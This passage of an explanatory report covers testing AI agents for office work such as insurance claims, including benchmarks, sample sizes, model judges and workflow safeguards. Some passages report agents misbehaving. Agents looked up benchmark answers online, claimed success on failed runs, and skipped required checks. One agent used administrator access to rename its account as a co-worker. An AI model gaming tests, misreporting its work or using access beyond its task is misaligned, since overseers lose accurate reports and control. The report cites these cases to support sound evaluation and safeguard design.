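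That figure measures output quality. The other 26% may include both reports with a serious mistake and correct reports that were slightly less well written, so an insurer can't use that share as an error rate. Artificial Analysis' separate *GDPval-AA v2.1* ranking uses Elo ratings, a system from chess based on how often one competitor beats another. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. On the usual Elo scale, a ten-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons, so the three are practically level. The ratings don't show how much of any model's work a firm could use.

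The Remote Labor Index, which has a stricter standard, consists of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts their total value at more than $140,000 and the work involved at over 6,000 hours, or about 25 hours per project. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good. Import AI (2026) reported that the best rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 achieved the higher rate. Some of the rise may come from better scaffolds, since the announcement quoted in Human Progress' *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* mentions stronger scaffolds as well as newer models.

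Many of the projects are in architecture, animation, audio and design, so the index is weak evidence of how well agents handle claims. It also does not measure whether agents succeed repeatedly.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests are closer to office work. In the tax version, agents have to go through a client's records, find issues that the client may have missed and prepare the tax work. An attempt passes if it earns at least 95% of the points on a marking scheme. The law version covers contract review, due diligence, research memos, regulatory filings and litigation support, and the agent has to work out for itself what the client needs. Four models with published scores on both show how much the choice of task matters:

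| Model | Tax | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.8% | 26.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.2% | 23.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.8% | 36.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.0% | 31.6% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads the tax test, where GPT-6 Astra passes less than half as often. In law, GPT-6 Astra does better than Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Surge AI ranks the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first with 41.4%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 26.5% and Gemini 4 Neon with 26.2%. The law results would therefore be a poor guide for an accountancy firm choosing an agent. Both tests report average success, not success on every attempt. Surge AI also builds simulated workplaces for training models, so it has some interest in showing that models still need training.

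These scores are much lower than the ones suppliers put at the top of their announcements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page reports 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning unfamiliar puzzles. The same model passes 4.8% of attempts at the tax work. Part of the gap is due to the 95% pass mark, which a tax return with one important omission might miss, though a client would probably reject that return too.

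### Why scores may not carry over to a firm's own work

Brand and Burnham reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). They expect agents to become more useful in practice as scores on these tests rise. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that an agent could do a whole job.

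Real records are also messier than most test data. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave models 150 customer support tasks at a simulated computer-parts retailer, which they built at Surge AI. A language model graded the results using criteria written by people. In one task, a customer wanted a graphics card from "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database spelled "VortexLabs". Three models searched for the customer's spelling, found nothing and replied that the shop didn't stock the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also got an empty result, but then searched by product name. In December 2025, the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks.

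Newer models are better at this kind of work, but their performance still drops substantially when conditions get worse. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared tasks in a clean setting with the same tasks after the researchers added realistic hazards. The five models that did best in the clean setting fell from 92.9% to 46.3%. GPT-6 Astra moved from fifth place to first, and Gemini 3.8 Flash dropped from joint third to eighth, so the clean ranking was a poor guide to which agent would perform best with the hazards.

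Most of that loss came from tasks the agent failed on every attempt, rather than from inconsistency between attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 93% of the clean tasks on a single attempt, but only 44% of the tasks with hazards, even counting the best of four attempts. An organisation that saw such a drop would gain little from running the agent again. It would have to remove the hazards or give those cases to staff.

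Test makers also need to know the right answers in advance, and agents can look those answers up if they are on the internet. While preparing the final version of their study, the Princeton researchers found many cases where an agent had gone straight to a website that hosted the GAIA answers. The answers were also in a folder that the agent could open. The researchers blocked the known websites and the agent's access to the answers in the folder. Artificial Analysis (2026) avoids the problem in its AA-Briefcase test by keeping the tasks private. The test simulates office projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 led in September 2026, ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

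The answer keys in published tests are sometimes wrong. Of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, 24 had known faults. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the corrected set describes some answer keys with the wrong passenger details and others that required the agent to cancel flights the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel, so an agent that followed the policy would fail. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% on the full set and 71.8% on the 26 tasks without known faults. A buyer who saw only the lower figure might have rejected the model because of faults in the test.

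The Princeton researchers also found errors in their own work. The preprint's consistency formula wrongly gave zero to any task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored 0 instead of 0.36. The GAIA scaffold also failed on every task with an Excel file because it lacked a software component. Both faults made agents look worse than they were, and the Excel failures would have looked like a weakness of the models.

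An old test may stop distinguishing good agents from better ones. On 20 November 2026, GPT-5.1, a model from 2025, led OpenRouter's airline leaderboard, which uses a successor to *τ-bench*, with 80.0%. A year of progress has probably made agents better at changing bookings. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to companies that host models, says it uses the test to compare those companies, not to measure the models' capability.

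For many organisations, the biggest omission from these tests is old software. Ritchie and colleagues gave every model complete descriptions of the retailer's tools and let it use them without limit. A hospital may have a records system with no such descriptions, a login that expires every 15 minutes and fields that staff have used for another purpose since 2009. The tests don't include systems like that, so the scores can't show how agents would handle one.

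A buyer can still use published results to make a shortlist, starting with the test closest to the work the agent would do. The buyer should ask each supplier how many times the agent attempted each task, on what share of tasks it succeeded every time, and whether the tested agent had the same model, scaffold and settings as the product on sale.

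## Testing an agent on the organisation's own cases

An insurer can find out how an agent handles its claims only by testing the agent on those claims, and few organisations have the test data they need. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no fixed set of test cases with known answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between live versions. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, which a Singapore government agency owns, paired 17 organisations, including banks and hospitals, with specialist testing firms. Its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) concludes that nobody had the right test data ready.

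### Choosing the cases and agreeing the answers

A random sample of 300 past claims would contain only about three of a type that makes up 1% of the total, which is too few if mistakes on that type are expensive. The insurer should therefore sort its past claims by type, sample randomly within each type, and take extra from the rare and costly ones. It also needs to record each type's share of live claims so that it can correct for the extra cases later.

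*Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of language models that apply legal eligibility rules, describes one way to sort cases, in which experts tag each as ordinary, edge or corner. Corner cases cover exceptions that override other rules. The right answer can be "eligible", "ineligible" or "undetermined". An insurer also needs some undetermined cases, because models often pick a definite answer when none is correct.

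Each file should look as it did before anyone decided the case. If it still contains a clerk's closing note, the agent can copy the decision.

Two experts then decide each case separately, without seeing the agent's output or the original decision, and a third settles any differences, which the insurer should record. Even careful experts sometimes disagree. In one set of 84 agent runs examined in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), two experts agreed about 89.3% of the runs when judging whether the agent had succeeded. Where reasonable experts differ, the insurer can accept either answer or report those cases separately.

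Some work, such as summarising a hospital stay, has no single right answer, but experts can still grade it blind. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a study in which twelve doctors graded summaries of 1,294 real stays without knowing which half were written by AI and which half were the clinicians' originals.

The insurer should decide what counts as a failure, and how many failures it will accept, before it tests the agent. Otherwise a manager who likes the agent will be tempted to excuse its mistakes one at a time. The choice of measure can also change which agent the insurer picks. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), which tested ten models on public-service work, selecting for few errors favoured one of the least productive models, because none of the files it wrote contradicted the records or was boilerplate.

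### Running and scoring the test

The agent works on a copy of the organisation's systems, which the testers reset before each run. They run every case several times to see whether the agent fails on the same cases each time or on different ones.

They also reword requests without changing the meaning. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), a model answered 1,664 questions about patients in two wordings each. For 38 questions, it got one wording right and the other wrong. That is only 2.3% of the questions, but nearly half as many as the 78 it got wrong in the original wording.

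Next, the testers deliberately cause faults, such as a policy look-up that times out or returns a blank. In the Singapore pilot, the testing firm Resaro introduced missing values, wrong numbers and logical errors into 100 ordinary queries to an anti-money-laundering assistant. The testers also have to change the answer key to match the fault. If the policy record is blank, the right answer is probably to escalate the claim.

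An agent's own report of what it did is a poor basis for scoring. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that in some customer service tests, agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of the runs they had failed. Testers should compare the final state of the records with the answer key and also check the message to the customer.

An agent can leave correct records even when it has taken a dangerous shortcut. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took correct runs by agents working in simulated health records and planted one error in each. In 38 of them, the error was a missing laboratory check that should have come before an order. The benchmark's own grader passed all 38 because the order was right. Likewise, an agent handling insurance claims could pay a valid claim without opening the policy, and the fault would show only when it paid a claim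 on a lapsed policy. The test should therefore also score whether the agent took the required steps.

The scoring program needs testing too. *trajectory-judge* (2026) cites evidence that checks of the final state can credit a run that returned nothing, for example when the right action is to leave the records alone. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking workflows, guards against such faults by testing its graders on runs whose correct scores are known. These include a correct solution for every task, runs with no actions, and deliberately wrong runs, such as one with an approval from the wrong person.

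The last step is to sort the failures by how serious their consequences would be, which the total does not show. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a system that answered questions about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, made errors on 12.2% of questions, while experts disagreed with one another on 13.6%. But 33 of the system's 57 errors were clinically significant, compared with 12 of the experts' 64 disagreements.

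### How much a test result proves

Suppose the agent gets all 300 test claims right. Its true error rate may still be above zero, because the sample may have missed the claims it gets wrong. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct results would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. Higher rates would make 300 correct results less likely, so the insurer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. After *n* cases with no errors, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n.

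| Cases without an error | Highest error rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Many real tests are near the top of this table. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) draws on ten test suites, nine of them for legal and commercial document review, with between 9 and 100 cases each.

If the agent makes three errors in 300 cases, the observed rate is 1%, but the 95% range runs from roughly 0.2% to 2.9%. That is good enough for the task where an error costs £200, because the whole range is below the 3.75% limit. For the task where an error costs £5,000, the true rate could be above or below the 1.11% limit.

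By the same arithmetic, the insurer can accept at most five errors in 300 cases if it wants to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3.75%. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would pass about 92% of the time, but one with a true rate of 2.5%, which is also good enough, would pass only about 24% of the time. A small test that screens out bad agents also rejects many acceptable ones, and testing more cases reduces this problem.

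Showing that an agent's error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a mistake, because an agent with an error rate of exactly 0.1% would have about a 5% chance (0.999^3,000) of getting through that many. Even an agent with a true error rate of 0.05% would have only a 22% chance of doing so.

Running the same cases again does not solve the problem. Suppose that 1% of claims have a feature that the agent always misreads. A test of 60 claims has a 55% chance of including none of them. Running each claim five times produces 300 results, but the chance of missing the fault is still 55%. With 300 different claims, it would be 5%. Repeated runs measure the agent's consistency, but for estimating its error rate the sample size is closer to 60 than to 300. Ghafouri handled this by resampling whole tasks when calculating confidence intervals, so that all the runs of a task stayed together.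 Several claims from one customer, or from one clinic that fills in its forms oddly, cause the same problem.

The insurer also has to undo its oversampling. It multiplies each kind's error rate by that kind's share of live claims and adds the results:

| Illustration: kind of claim | Share of live claims | Errors in 100 test claims | Added to overall error rate | Cost of an error | Expected loss per live claim |
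|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 1 | 0.90% | £200 | £1.80 |
| Messy | 9% | 6 | 0.54% | £200 | £1.08 |
| Rare and costly | 1% | 20 | 0.20% | £5,000 | £10.00 |
| All | 100% | 27 in 300 | 1.64% | | £12.88 |

The raw score of 27 errors in 300, or 9%, overstates the agent's error rate more than fivefold. But the 1.64% is also misleading, because more than three quarters of the expected loss comes from 1% of claims, as the last column shows. The insurer should give those claims to staff.

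Oversampling rare claims also makes the estimate of the overall error rate less precise. One error in 100 ordinary claims is consistent with a true rate as high as 5.4%, and ordinary claims are nine tenths of the work. An insurer that wants a precise overall estimate needs to test several hundred ordinary claims in addition to the rare ones.

### A hospital's test programme

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, took part in the 2025 pilot. Its application is simpler than an agent. It reads colonoscopy and tissue reports, extracts eight facts such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends follow-up according to American guidelines. The hospital hoped to use it at scale without someone checking each summary.

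AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes a hospital's test of an AI application. The hospital supplied about 100 anonymised past reports, with correct answers from its own experts. SoftServe, a consultancy, wrote programs that compared the facts and recommendation the application produced with those answers. The work took the two teams about 30 hours.

The recommendation was sometimes right even though one of the facts was wrong, because several criteria can lead to the same advice. A test that scored only the recommendation would have missed these errors. The testers also found that their program left out some unusual cases. They had planned to check that the experts' answers followed the guidelines, but didn't during the pilot.

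The results are confidential. Even with a perfect score on 100 reports, the true error rate could have been as high as 3%, which is high for a system that nobody checks. The case study says that 100 documents can't capture the variety of real reports, and suggests validating 1,000. If the system made no errors on those, the upper limit on its error rate would fall to 0.3%.

A larger test at the National Heart Centre Singapore used the discharge summaries of 600 patients. According to the website of Pair, the government AI tool being tested, the tool matched human auditors 96% of the time across 19 items used to predict a patient's risk of dying within a year. This figure is the accuracy per item, so if errors were independent, only 46% of patients would have all 19 items right. Depending on how the errors cluster, the true share could be from 24% to 96%.

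### Grading with a second model

Running 300 claims five times in each of two wordings produces 3,000 results, more than most experts have time to read. Many organisations therefore use a second language model, known as a judge, to grade them.

A model that judges an agent's work needs the evidence behind the agent's answer. Ghafouri gave six open models 416 runs with a planted error, along with the correct originals. When given only the task and the final answer, the judges flagged 56% of the correct runs and couldn't pick out errors that left the answer unchanged. When also given the agent's actions and the data returned from the health records, they flagged only 7% of the correct runs and caught most of the errors. Misreported values remained the hardest errors to catch. In nine of the 40 explanations that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge identified a value that contradicted the record but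 still passed the run.

The organisation should measure how well its judge agrees with experts, and simple agreement is a bad measure. If an agent is right 96% of the time, a judge that passes everything will agree with the experts on 96% of cases while catching no errors. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

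A judge that passes every case gets a kappa of zero. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 for a judge given notes on what each case required, so a judge with good notes can do well.

Two other figures are more useful for estimating an error rate: the share of errors the judge catches, *c*, and the share of good results it wrongly rejects, *f*. In *CXBench* (2026), a test of regulated customer service, an expert reviewed 120 runs and failed 93. The judge caught 83 of the 93 and rejected four of the 27 good runs, so *c* was 89% and *f* was 15%. But ten of the 33 runs the judge passed were failures.

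If the true error rate is *e*, the judge will report a rate of

r = e × c + (1 − e) × f

and solving for *e* gives

e = (r − f) / (c − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends an equivalent formula from medical screening. Suppose a judge catches half the errors and never rejects a good result. If it reports a 2% error rate, the true rate is 2% ÷ 0.5, or 4%. The reported rate is well within the 3.75% limit, but the true rate exceeds it. If the judge also rejects 1% of good results, it reports a true rate of 4% as 2.96%. The formula then gives (2.96% − 1%) ÷ (50% − 1%), which is again 4%.

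In practice the insurer has to estimate *c*. If the judge caught 20 of 40 known errors, the 95% range for *c* is 34% to 66%. If the judge never rejects a correct result, a reported failure rate of 2% means a true rate between 3.0% and 5.9%. Chance in the test itself widens that range. The insurer would have to read about 1,000 results to find 40 real errors by an agent that fails 4% of the time. Planting errors is quicker, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

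Lee and colleagues also work out when the experts' time is better spent grading the agent directly. If a judge is equally accurate on good and bad results, and the experts label a large random sample, the judge must be more accurate than the agent to give a more precise estimate than direct grading. For an agent that is right 96% of the time, the judge would have to be right about 96.6% of the time. None of the seven judges they considered on one widely used benchmark met this condition, although a judge did on an easier benchmark. An insurer with a fairly good agent may therefore learn more about the agent's error rate from 300 results graded by people than from thousands graded by a model.

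Li lists known biases in judges towards longer answers, answers in a particular position and a model's own output, although neither Li nor Ghafouri found that judges consistently favoured their own model family. A bigger concern for buyers is that better agents make more convincing mistakes. On the same web tasks, all 15 automated graders Li compared accepted the strongest agent's failed runs more often than other agents' failed runs.

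A judge's error rates may change when the agent does. On coding tasks, Li found that correcting a judge's scores with error rates measured on the previous version of the agent raised the average error in comparing the two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that using the same corrections for two models can make the worse one look better. An organisation should have experts grade a fresh random sample of each new version's outputs, following *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026).

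Someone also has to act on the judge's findings. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. People who read 100 conversations confirmed 23 defects, but the automatic check had failed none of those conversations. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge noted suspected bugs in 125. Most of these notes concerned order confirmation. The judge's scoring form had no category for that, so the judge filed them under "brand voice", and the check that could block a release never read those scores. No formula can estimate the true defect rate from a check that would report zero whatever the agent did.

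Ordinary rules are a useful supplement for errors that a program can define. In Ghafouri's experiment, a majority vote of the judges caught 87% of planted errors, a rule-based checker caught 71%, and the two together caught 97%.

### How a good score can mislead

Once developers have read a failed case and changed the agent to fix it, that case no longer shows how the agent handles unfamiliar work. *Trace2Policy* (2026), which describes a system for auditing waybills (shipping documents), keeps three sets apart: 993 waybills used in development, 1,462 held back, and 894 from a recent week to check whether the work had changed. *CXBench*, by contrast, tests its judge on the same 120 runs that its developers had used to refine it, so the resulting figures don't show how well the judge handles unfamiliar runs.

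Held-back cases also become a less reliable test the more often a team uses them to compare versions of an agent. Suppose a team tries 20 versions on the same 100 cases, and every version has a true error rate of 3%. If the versions' mistakes are unrelated, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. The team should choose a version on one set of cases and measure its error rate on another.

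A sample can also be too easy, often because someone has cleaned the data. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested a system on the records of 300 patients, then excluded 23 for poor data or insufficient information. Excluding them is sensible in a study of clinical reasoning, but a live system would have to deal with those patients too.

The system flagged all 206 patients in whom a clinician found a significant problem, but it identified the problems fully correctly in only 121 of them. The clinician saw the system's output while reviewing each patient, which the study acknowledges probably inflated agreement. If the system and the clinician both missed a problem, the test counted no error.

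Using past decisions as the answer key causes a similar distortion. The coders at the Malaysian hospital were right 76.4% of the time, so a perfect agent marked against their codes would score 76.4%, and an agent that reproduced all their mistakes would score 100%. Past decisions are an easy way to find cases worth testing, but experts still need to decide the answers afresh.

People tend to trust an answer key more the longer it has been in use. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports developers of coding agents saying that teams come to treat tests as the truth simply because they exist. An insurer should therefore keep adding new kinds of claim to its test as shadow running on live cases reveals them, and rerun the test whenever the supplier updates the model.

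## Designing the workflow so that fewer errors do harm

Testing shows how often an agent makes mistakes, but how many of them reach a customer, a bank account or a permanent record depends on the design of the workflow, which a firm can change without waiting for a better model.

### Fixed steps or a free agent

A firm can put a whole written procedure in a model's instructions and let the model work through it, or it can have ordinary software release one step at a time, waiting for the model to report a result before releasing the next. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) compared the two approaches on 13 business procedures, such as classifying dangerous goods and detecting referral fraud. Four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) completed 15,475 trials in all.

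The most worrying result came from a procedure for checking business customers' identities. When given the whole procedure at once, the models reached 31% to 49% of their correct answers without running the prescribed checks. A bank that scored only the answers would have counted these as successes. When the server released one step at a time, the share fell to between 0% and 8%.

The effect on accuracy depended on the model. The smallest model gained 6.5 percentage points when counting only correct answers from runs that followed the procedure. The three larger models lost between 2.5 and 4.7 points of ordinary accuracy, though some of that loss may not matter. In a separate comparison using one of the larger models, DeepSeek V3.2, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 78.0%, but correct answers that followed the procedure fell only from 78.4% to 77.8%, because most of the lost answers had come from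 shortcuts. The loss was real on branching procedures, where it helps to look ahead.

Schabert and Peters counted a run as following the procedure if it used at least half the expected tools, which is lenient. When they required every tool, two of the larger models did slightly worse with fixed steps than without them. Fixed steps stop a model from skipping the procedure altogether, but they don't guarantee that it does everything in each step.

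Rewriting the procedure helped more than changing how the model received it. DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy rose from 61% to 83% when the procedure named the tool for each step, gave exact thresholds and covered unusual cases. A firm should probably do this first, since it takes only a few days of an expert's time and doesn't restrict what the model can do.

### Ordinary code for rules and arithmetic

Adding up receipts, comparing dates and applying a policy limit need no judgement, so a short program can do them the same way every time, at almost no cost. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) describes a system for assigning customs codes in which the stages are fixed and the model handles only narrow tasks within them. It argues that where the stages are known in advance, this design gives less variable results and makes faults easier to trace.

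The drawback is that someone has to write the rules and keep them up to date. A model can help write them. In *Compiled AI* (2026), a model writes small functions that fit into tested templates. It took 9,600 tokens (the fragments of text that suppliers charge for) to generate the code, which then ran without the model.

*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a larger version of this idea at Microsoft, where agents handle faults in a cloud network. An agent investigates each new kind of fault, and if repeated runs follow the same steps, the system gradually turns those steps into fixed code. Over eight months, the share of runs that needed no model rose from zero to about 45%, and the cost per incident fell by more than 70%. One of these fixed programs later broke when an update changed the format of a device's output, and the system returned the work to the model until the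 new format had been dealt with.

A claims department may not be able to copy this, because Microsoft's system handles tens of thousands of incidents a month, many of them repeats. Its default rule requires at least 50 successful runs, along with tests and a human review, before removing the model from a path. Fifty successes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.8%, so the tests and the review have to provide much of the evidence that the path is reliable.

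### Limiting what a mistake can do

**Narrow permissions** prevent mistakes that nobody thought to forbid. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a co-worker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, which was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Without access to the administration page it could not have renamed the account, though it might still have written to the wrong person.

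An insurer could let its agent read policies but not edit them, add notes to a claim but not delete them, and send payments only to the bank account already on file. Every permission the insurer withholds leaves some work for staff, such as updating a customer's bank details.

**Drafts and delays** give the firm time to catch a mistake. In Malik's system, an agent facing an unfamiliar fault can read anything but must wait for approval before it changes anything. For small payments, holding them until the evening is less burdensome and lets staff or software cancel a wrong one before the money leaves, although Laura would wait a few hours longer for her AUD 250.

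**Limits on amounts** cap the loss from each error and from repeated errors. A limit of AUD 500 per payment would stop the agent from paying Laura AUD 2,500, but not from paying AUD 250 on a claim for AUD 25. A daily limit helps with faults that affect every claim. Suppose an insurer normally pays 100 claims of AUD 200 a day and stops the agent once it has paid AUD 30,000 that day. If a changed form makes the agent pay double, it will stop after 75 claims, having overpaid AUD 15,000, and staff will learn of the fault that day instead of at the next audit. A surge of claims after a real storm could also reach the daily limit, so the insurer needs a way to raise it when the weather service confirms the storm.

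**Protection against paying twice** matters whenever a step can be retried. Suppose the agent pays Laura, the bank's confirmation doesn't arrive in time, and the agent tries again. Payment systems usually guard against this with an idempotency key, a reference sent with each request so that the system ignores a second request with the same reference. Wang and colleagues point out that this can fail with agents, because the model rewrites the request each time and a key derived from its contents may change. Restoring the agent to an earlier saved state can also lead to a second payment, because it erases the agent's record of the first payment without reversing that payment.

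The insurer should therefore have ordinary code build the key from something the model can't alter, such as "claim 4471, payment 1". That code should also check for an existing payment before trying again. If Laura later finds a receipt she forgot to include, the extra payment needs a new number, which the agent shouldn't be able to issue.

### Where to put the checks

The best evidence on where to put checks in a workflow comes from failed runs. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues published an analysis of 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents work together. For each run, they recorded where the first fatal fault entered, whether anything in the record contradicted it, and what might have stopped it.

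In the 88 runs where the timing could be measured, the median fault entered 18% of the way through, or at about step 9 of a 50-step run. The visible failure typically came after a further two thirds of the run. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record held evidence of the mistake before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one run, an agent responsible for verification noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

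Noticing a problem didn't help much either. Something flagged an error in 29 runs, but no response fully removed it. Typically the agents made a new plan based on the same false belief. Restoring the agents to their state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would have repeated it after being restored.

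A language model, Claude, did the annotation, and no person has yet checked a sample of it. Claude placed the start of the fault within one step of an earlier human label in 59% of the 88 runs, though the human labels marked the decisive mistake, which can come later than the first. Most of the tasks were research questions and programming, and in 92 runs the agents changed nothing in any shared or outside system, so the study is better evidence about how false beliefs spread than about wrong payments. Because it covers only failures, it can't show how often successful runs also contain contrary evidence, which would set off false alarms.

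Even so, the results are a good reason not to leave all the checking to the end. The first check should be whether the agent has the right task, and it should happen before any work begins. In ten of the failed runs, all from one system, a managing agent had given the others a garbled or different question. In a chain of agents like Allianz's, each agent should receive Laura's original claim as well as the previous agent's summary.

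The next check should happen whenever the agent records a fact that later steps will use. Wang and colleagues judged that requiring a source for every stored fact would have been the most direct remedy in 20 runs, more runs than for any other control. For Laura's claim, the agent would record AUD 250 and its place on the receipt, and a program would confirm that the figure is there. This would catch an invented amount, but not an exclusion that the agent quotes correctly and misunderstands. A separate judge that reads the unused evidence might catch that, and the annotation suggests that such a judge could have addressed 74% of the failures. That figure is an opinion about past runs, which nobody reran with a judge in place.

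A final check should compare the bank's record with the agent's claim. *One Success Isn't Reliability* found that in many failures in business workflows, the agent changed records incorrectly but gave a plausible reply.

Checks also stop some correct cases. Suppose 25 of 1,000 claims contain an error, and a check catches 20 of them but also stops 5% of the correct claims, or about 49. Staff then have 69 claims to handle, which costs £414 if each takes £6 of their time. The check is well worth having if each error costs £200, because it prevents £4,000 of losses, but if each error costs £20 it prevents only £400 and the insurer would be slightly better off without it.

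The workflow also needs a safe response when something breaks. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 runs of one system and found that 26 had crashed when the model supplier's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of the 26, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A claims workflow should instead stop and pass the case to a person, with the original documents as well as the agent's conclusions.

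### Voting between runs

Another way to catch errors is to have the model do a step several times and compare the answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers, most of whom work at the technology company Cognizant, gave each move to a fresh run of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. The system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other, and it made every move correctly.

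Suppose each attempt is right with probability *p*, attempts are independent, and there is only one possible wrong answer. If the first answer to lead by *k* votes wins, the chance that the right one wins is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

This is because every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead can be paired with one in which every vote is reversed, so that the wrong answer ends *k* ahead. The first sequence is p^k / (1 − p)^k times as likely as the second. This ratio is the same for every pair, so it also gives the overall odds that the right answer wins.

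| Lead needed (*k*), with p = 95% | Step is right | All 100 steps are right | Average attempts per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 95% | 0.6% | 1 |
| 2 | 99.7% | 76% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 99.99% | 98.6% | 3.3 |

With voting, success over 100 steps rises from 0.6% to 98.6%, for a little over three times the cost of running the model. The lead that the winning answer needs grows only slowly with the length of the job, which is why a lead of three votes was enough for a million moves by a model that seldom made a mistake.

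The puzzle suits voting unusually well because the researchers supplied the strategy, every move had one correct answer in an exact format, and the model's mistakes were close to random. In two separate runs on 10,000 sampled moves, no move was wrong both times. The system discarded overlong and badly formatted answers because their errors tended to coincide. One move still took 18 rounds of voting, and Meyerson and colleagues warn that a single step with an unusually high error rate can make a long task fail.

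Office work has many such steps. Suppose an agent gets the policy check wrong on 2.5% of claims, 2% because it always misreads the same ambiguous exclusion and 0.5% because of random slips. Voting removes nearly all the slips but none of the misreadings, so the error rate falls only to about 2%. If the wrong answer is the more likely one, voting makes things worse. When each vote has a 40% chance of being right (*p* = 40%) and voting continues until one answer leads by three, the right answer wins only 23% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared single answers with majority votes of 64 on hard science questions. According to a later summary, voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the questions for one small model and 66% for another.

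In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3, a model whose reasoning can be switched on and off, and measured how often two runs that got the same question wrong gave the same answer. Switching reasoning on raised that share in all ten comparisons. On a science test with four options per question, it rose from 65% to 77% for the smaller model. The models were also wrong less often with reasoning on, so voting across runs was about as useful overall. But a firm that treats agreement between runs as proof that an answer is right should be more careful with a reasoning model, because its wrong answers are more likely to match.

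Having different models vote on an answer can make their errors less alike, but weak models can outvote a strong one. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Scores ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, so a vote that weighted the models equally could do worse than the best model alone.

Voting also requires answers that software can compare. Two runs can both give AUD 250 as the amount owed to Laura, but their letters explaining the decision will differ even if both are good. An insurer can use voting to settle the amount, the clause and the decision, and have the letter written afterwards. Voting has to happen before any action, because if three runs each made the payment, Laura would be paid three times.

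### Redesigning the insurance claim

In the earlier five-step illustration, the agent did every step, and between 2.5% and 4.3% of claims went wrong. The insurer's limit was 3.75%. The table below shows the same work divided between the model and ordinary code. The new error rates are invented, and an insurer would have to measure its own.

| Illustration: step | The model's part | The code's part | Error rate before | Error rate after |
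|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the claim | Finds the date, items and amounts, and notes where each appears | Confirms that the figures are on the receipt and that the policy belongs to the customer | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Check the policy | Decides whether an exclusion applies and quotes the clause | Checks dates and limits, and confirms that the clause exists | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Value the loss | Picks out items that aren't food | Adds up the rest and applies the limits | 1.0% | 0.3% |
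| Record the decision | None | Writes to the file by claim number, then reads the entry back | 0.2% | 0.05% |
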